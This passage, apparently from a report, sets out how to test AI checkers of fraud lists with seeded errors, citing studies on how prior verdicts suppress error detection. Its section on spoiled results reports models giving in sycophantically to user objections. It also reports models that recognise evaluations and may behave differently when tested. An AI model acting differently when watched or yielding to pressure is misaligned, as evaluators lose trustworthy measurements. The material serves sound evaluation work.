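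Each seeded error also needs a correct entry that looks like it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) made such pairs from internet standards, which are numbered documents that newer ones sometimes replace. Their models checked answers that cited a standard, and an answer was wrong if a newer document had replaced that standard by the date in the question. One correct twin cited the same standard at an earlier date, when it was still in force, so a model that objected to every old document would wrongly reject it. Another cited an old standard that a newer document had amended but not replaced.

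### Conditions and measures

The office gives the model each case in a new conversation. In the blind condition, it provides the documents without its own suspicion or the analyst's reason, and asks whether they show undeclared income. The other conditions add an earlier verdict. One version marks every case "suspected fraud", which is wrong for the seeded errors and right for the correct entries. A second marks every case "cleared", which reverses this. A third attributes the suspicion to a senior investigator. In all these conditions, the office asks the model to verify the case. It then repeats the "suspected fraud" version with the prompts it uses for ranking and enriching.

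The correction rate and the false alarm rate describe the checker in each condition. To measure how far an earlier verdict weakens the check, the office compares the same seeded errors with and without it, much as Kapetanovic and colleagues did with compliance messages:

laundering gap = correction rate when blind − correction rate with the wrong verdict shown

Shah and colleagues' experiment shows how large this gap can be. Even without a record of replacements, the models could work out from the two documents that one had replaced the other. The researchers then added a line from an incomplete record, which wrongly listed the cited standard as in force.

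| Model | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the faulty record | Laundering gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 92 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 58 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 54 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 33 points |

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, restored few of the catches the models had lost. Calling the line an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, restored most of them for every model except Gemma. But false alarms about amended standards also came back, so the models seem to have ignored the record rather than weighed it against the texts. An office that can't remove an earlier verdict could test such a label, as long as it counts both missed errors and false alarms.

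A small gap isn't enough to recommend a checker, since one that never catches an error has a gap of zero. The office should report the blind correction rate alongside the gap. It should also count induced errors case by case, because a few cases that the model gets right only when shown the wrong verdict can offset some of those errors in the overall gap.

A flag should count as a catch only if the model gives the right reason. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing code for computer chips. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty pieces but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The office should also decide in advance which objections count as false alarms. When Shah and colleagues gave models both texts but no record, the models objected to between 10 and 22 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but almost never because they thought a newer document had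 replaced it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the welfare office tests 400 cases, of which 300 are correct and 100 contain seeded errors, 20 of each kind. A case is "flagged" if the model's answer is that the file does not establish undeclared income.

| Condition | Seeded errors flagged (of 100) | Correct entries flagged (of 300) | Agreement with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify, blind | 64 | 24 | 78% |
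| Verify, "suspected fraud" | 40 | 9 | 88% |
| Verify, "suspected fraud" from a senior investigator | 31 | 6 | 91% |
| Verify, "cleared" | 81 | 60 | 65% |
| Rank, "suspected fraud" | 22 | 5 | 93% |
| Enrich, "suspected fraud" | 9 | 2 | 97% |

The laundering gap is 24 points, or 33 when the suspicion comes from a senior investigator. Suppose that after seeing the wrong verdict, the model missed 27 of the 64 errors it had caught blind, and caught 3 that it had missed before. The 27 new misses are induced errors. Marking correct entries "cleared" raised the false alarms from 24 to 60, which adds at least 36 induced errors.

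The results by kind of error tell the office what to repair.

| Seeded error (20 of each) | Flagged when blind | Flagged when marked "suspected fraud" |
|---|---|---|
| Stale fact | 15 | 10 |
| Mistaken identity | 17 | 12 |
| Wrong category | 16 | 11 |
| Unsupported reason | 14 | 6 |
| Evidence only outside the file | 2 | 1 |

The verdict does the most harm where the office has given an unsupported reason, perhaps because the model treats the suspicion as the missing support. Hiding the verdict hardly helps with the last group. If access to the register raised those two figures to 18 and 16, the office would gain far more from the register than from a blind check. The office should also stop calling its enriching prompt a review, since that prompt catches 9 errors in 100.

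### Why agreement is a useless score

In the example, the enriching prompt produces the highest agreement with the list but catches the fewest seeded errors. A checker's agreement score rises whenever it approves an entry, whether or not the entry is right.

Overall accuracy is misleading here too, as it was with the bank's sanctions alerts. On a live list with 5% wrong entries, the blind check would be right about 91% of the time and the check that saw "suspected fraud" about 94%. Yet by the earlier formula for remaining errors, 2.0% of the entries the blind check confirms would be wrong, compared with 3.2% of those the other check confirms. The blind check would, however, raise more false alarms, 76 per 1,000 entries instead of about 29.

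*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found the same illusion in real data. Fourteen models judged feedback that language models had written on students' faulty programs. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A majority vote recognised only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, which is still poor.

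### How many seeded errors are enough

A checker that catches all 100 seeded errors may still miss about 3% of such errors. A checker with that miss rate would get a perfect score in roughly one test in 20, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, a checker that catches all *n* seeded errors could still miss as many as 3/*n* of such errors, so an office that wants to rule out a 1% miss rate needs a test with about 300 seeded errors and no misses.

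We therefore learn little about the best models from small tests. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 errors planted in a spreadsheet, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%. With the office's 20 errors of each kind, a perfect score on one kind would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. Across the whole test, catching 40 of 100 errors implies a true correction rate between about 30% and 50%.

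Comparing two conditions takes fewer cases, because each case serves as its own control and only the answers that differ between conditions count. If the verdict had no effect, answers would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split as uneven as 27 to 3 would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. The smallest result that passes the usual 5% threshold is six changes, all in the same direction.

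Repeating the same question adds little to the sample. When Mahmud drew five answers per item from three models, 93 to 94% of items received the same answer every time. Testing new errors is more informative, and the choice of errors can change the result. In Shah and colleagues' pilot test, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only one of its 11 catches, but it lost 8 of 17 in the main test, which mostly used different replacements.

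### ErrorBench and the number of errors

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested the effect of telling a model how many errors to expect. In the test, called ErrorBench and published in July 2026, six models looked for language errors in 123 four-sentence passages from essays, each containing three to seven errors. Some prompts gave no number, and others gave the true number, two more, or two fewer.

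When the stated number rose by four, from "two fewer" to "two more", GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.28 to 3.74 more errors. The counts from two Gemini models barely changed, but they were two to three errors too low whatever the prompt, so their steadiness isn't a sign of accuracy.

Giving the models the true number of errors hardly improved how well they located them. On 83 passages, a score for reporting the right number of errors rose by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a score for making the right corrections rose by 0.04. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, it found the same error and reported five others that weren't real.

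An office that asks its model to find "the 50 wrong entries" may well get about 50 and learn nothing from the total. The office should leave the number out of the request and check which entries the model flags.

### An audit of models reviewing manuscripts

In an August 2026 audit, Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference (*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, 2026). Each error contradicted something left in the paper, and Alharbi verified that a reviewer could detect it. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers.

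With a natural prompt, which asked for an ordinary review, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. A verification prompt told them to compare the numbers in the abstract with the results and the claims about figures with the figures. It raised detection to 22.2%, so the models still missed 78%. The kind of error mattered more than the prompt. These are the rates with the natural prompt when the models received only the text:

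| Planted error | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Pixtral-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 28% | 67% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 1% | 36% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |

An average detection rate across kinds of error would depend mostly on how many of each kind the tester had planted. Neither model found a reversed trend, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising, though a person can easily check for one. When the models received the figures as well as the text, they detected fewer errors and gave the papers higher scores. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the models had not received.

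The audit shows that a model asked for a general review can miss most errors, but its rates don't apply to current models. Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and graded the reviews, which may have improved its own results. Alharbi regraded 63 of the judgments, however, and agreed with 92% of them. The study counted only the errors that were caught, so the verification prompt may also have produced more unfounded objections.

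More capable models can struggle with the same task. *FLAWS* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none identified even half of 115 errors planted in papers from outside machine learning.

### Where models do find wrong labels

Models are much better at finding wrong labels in the datasets that researchers use to train and test AI. People made these lists, at least in part, and many contain a surprising number of mistakes. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items it examined in two collections of logic problems. Correcting these errors raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

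In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a model's apparent failures to find faulty physics questions. Experts examined questions from three collections, drawn from public sources, on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The model was wrong in only 4 of 152 cases. In the rest, the problem was in the question, the official answer or the grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

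How often such a flag is right varies greatly:

- In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which used the pattern of models' answers to find suspicious labels, 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones.
- *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) used a numerical check on mathematical statements that a dataset listed as correct. All 41 flagged statements in one collection had real defects, and 8 of 12 in another.
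- *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which most models rejected the official answer. A model with web search confirmed an error in only 23.8% of them, and people upheld 46 of 50 of its decisions.
- Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, flagged photographs when two image models both disagreed with the label. The flags became less reliable as the researchers accepted less confident disagreements.

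Deleting suspect labels can also improve training. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) found in *EVADE* that removing errors detected by language models improved a model trained on sentence pairs more than removing errors detected by human annotators.

These methods have advantages that the welfare office's checker lacks. In the physics and cybersecurity work, the models answered the question themselves before anyone compared their answer with the label, and they had learned about the subject in training. People or independent sources then checked the flags. Most of the results show how many flags were right, but not how many wrong labels the models missed.

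Some of the "correct" closed cases in the office's answer key will be wrong. Before scoring the test, someone should investigate every flag on a supposedly correct entry and every miss on a seeded one. Mahmud found that in 6 of 120 pairs the supposedly faulty code worked properly, and those six pairs had produced half of all the apparent misses.

### What can spoil the results

Comparing two prompts shows the effect of the verdict only if the prompts differ in nothing else. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found violations of this rule in *SycEval*, the sycophancy test by Fanous and colleagues. *SycEval* found that models give in more often when the user objects before they answer than when the user objects afterwards. But at the two mildest levels of objection, only the early version named a specific answer. When Gupta and colleagues named one in both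 versions, the models gave in less often to the early objection than to the later one in three of five comparisons.

The other problem was where the prompt told the model to answer briefly. Moving this instruction from the user's objection to the original question lowered the rate of giving in by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and had no detectable effect on Qwen3-4B. All the models in that study were small, so the size of the effect may differ in other models, but the change is easy to make. The welfare office should keep its output instructions in the same place and add a condition with a neutral note, such as the date on which an analyst opened the case. If the neutral note also changes the answers, the verdict can't be the only cause of the changes.

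Seeded errors may also be too easy to catch. Mahmud compared real faults in chip code with artificial ones, made by changing a single operator in the same 42 designs. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Randomly switching "fraud" to "no fraud" in the welfare office's files would probably create equally obvious contradictions. Asking a model to write subtler errors also takes work. In *FLAWS*, only 7% of the errors GPT-5 inserted into papers outside machine learning survived screening. The office's best source is its own past mistakes, such as those claimants exposed on appeal, though even these may be easier to catch than average because somebody noticed them.

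A model used to grade the checker can have the same blind spots as the checker. If the checker's objections are in a separate field, people need to grade only the reasons. A panel of AI graders can also mislead. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the graders' shared errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that even graders with "almost perfect" agreement with people could produce many false differences. The paper recommends correcting the scores with a sample that people have graded.

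A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time. For each of three companies, the newest model did better than the company's other models. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. To make its test less obvious, the office can use its live prompt and file format, avoid names that look invented, and send one case per conversation, so that the model never sees that a quarter of the cases are wrong.

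### Seeding errors in live lists

The most realistic test is to plant known errors in the lists the checker handles every day. This also reveals changes that a single test before launch would miss, such as a new model version or a new kind of fraud file.

Suppose the office adds 25 seeded errors a month and its checker normally catches 40% of them, or ten. If the checker has not changed, it will catch four or fewer in only about one month in 100, so a result that low is a good reason to investigate. If the checker now catches only 20%, the office has a 42% chance of seeing a result that low in any one month and about an 80% chance within three.

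The seeded errors also help the office to estimate how many real ones its list contains. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct a model's raw results with its two error rates. With the earlier symbols, where *d* is the correction rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

share of wrong entries = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

If the checker flags 48 of 1,000 live entries, with *d* at 40% and *f* at 3%, about 49 of the entries (4.9%) are wrong, and the checker has caught roughly 20 of them. If the seeded errors are easier to catch than the real ones, *d* will be too high and the estimated error rate too low.

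Live seeding can also measure the caseworkers' part in error laundering. The office could withhold the model's confirmation from caseworkers for a random half of the seeded errors that the model confirms. If caseworkers open the identity register less often when they see the confirmation, the check is making them trust wrong entries more.

These tests need safeguards because each seeded case contains a false accusation. The office should use invented claimants, with matching records in a test copy of the register, and never attach a false suspicion to a real person. Its payment system must block any action on a seeded case, even if every reviewer approves it. Someone outside the team should keep the key and remove each case by a fixed date. Staff should know that seeded cases exist, but not which ones they are.

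The seeded cases must also stay out of exports, the database of past decisions, and any list shared with other agencies, because errors are hard to withdraw once copied, as happened with the Dutch fraud list. If an escaped error could kill someone, as on a military target list, the test is acceptable only on a separate copy with no connection to the people and systems that carry out strikes.
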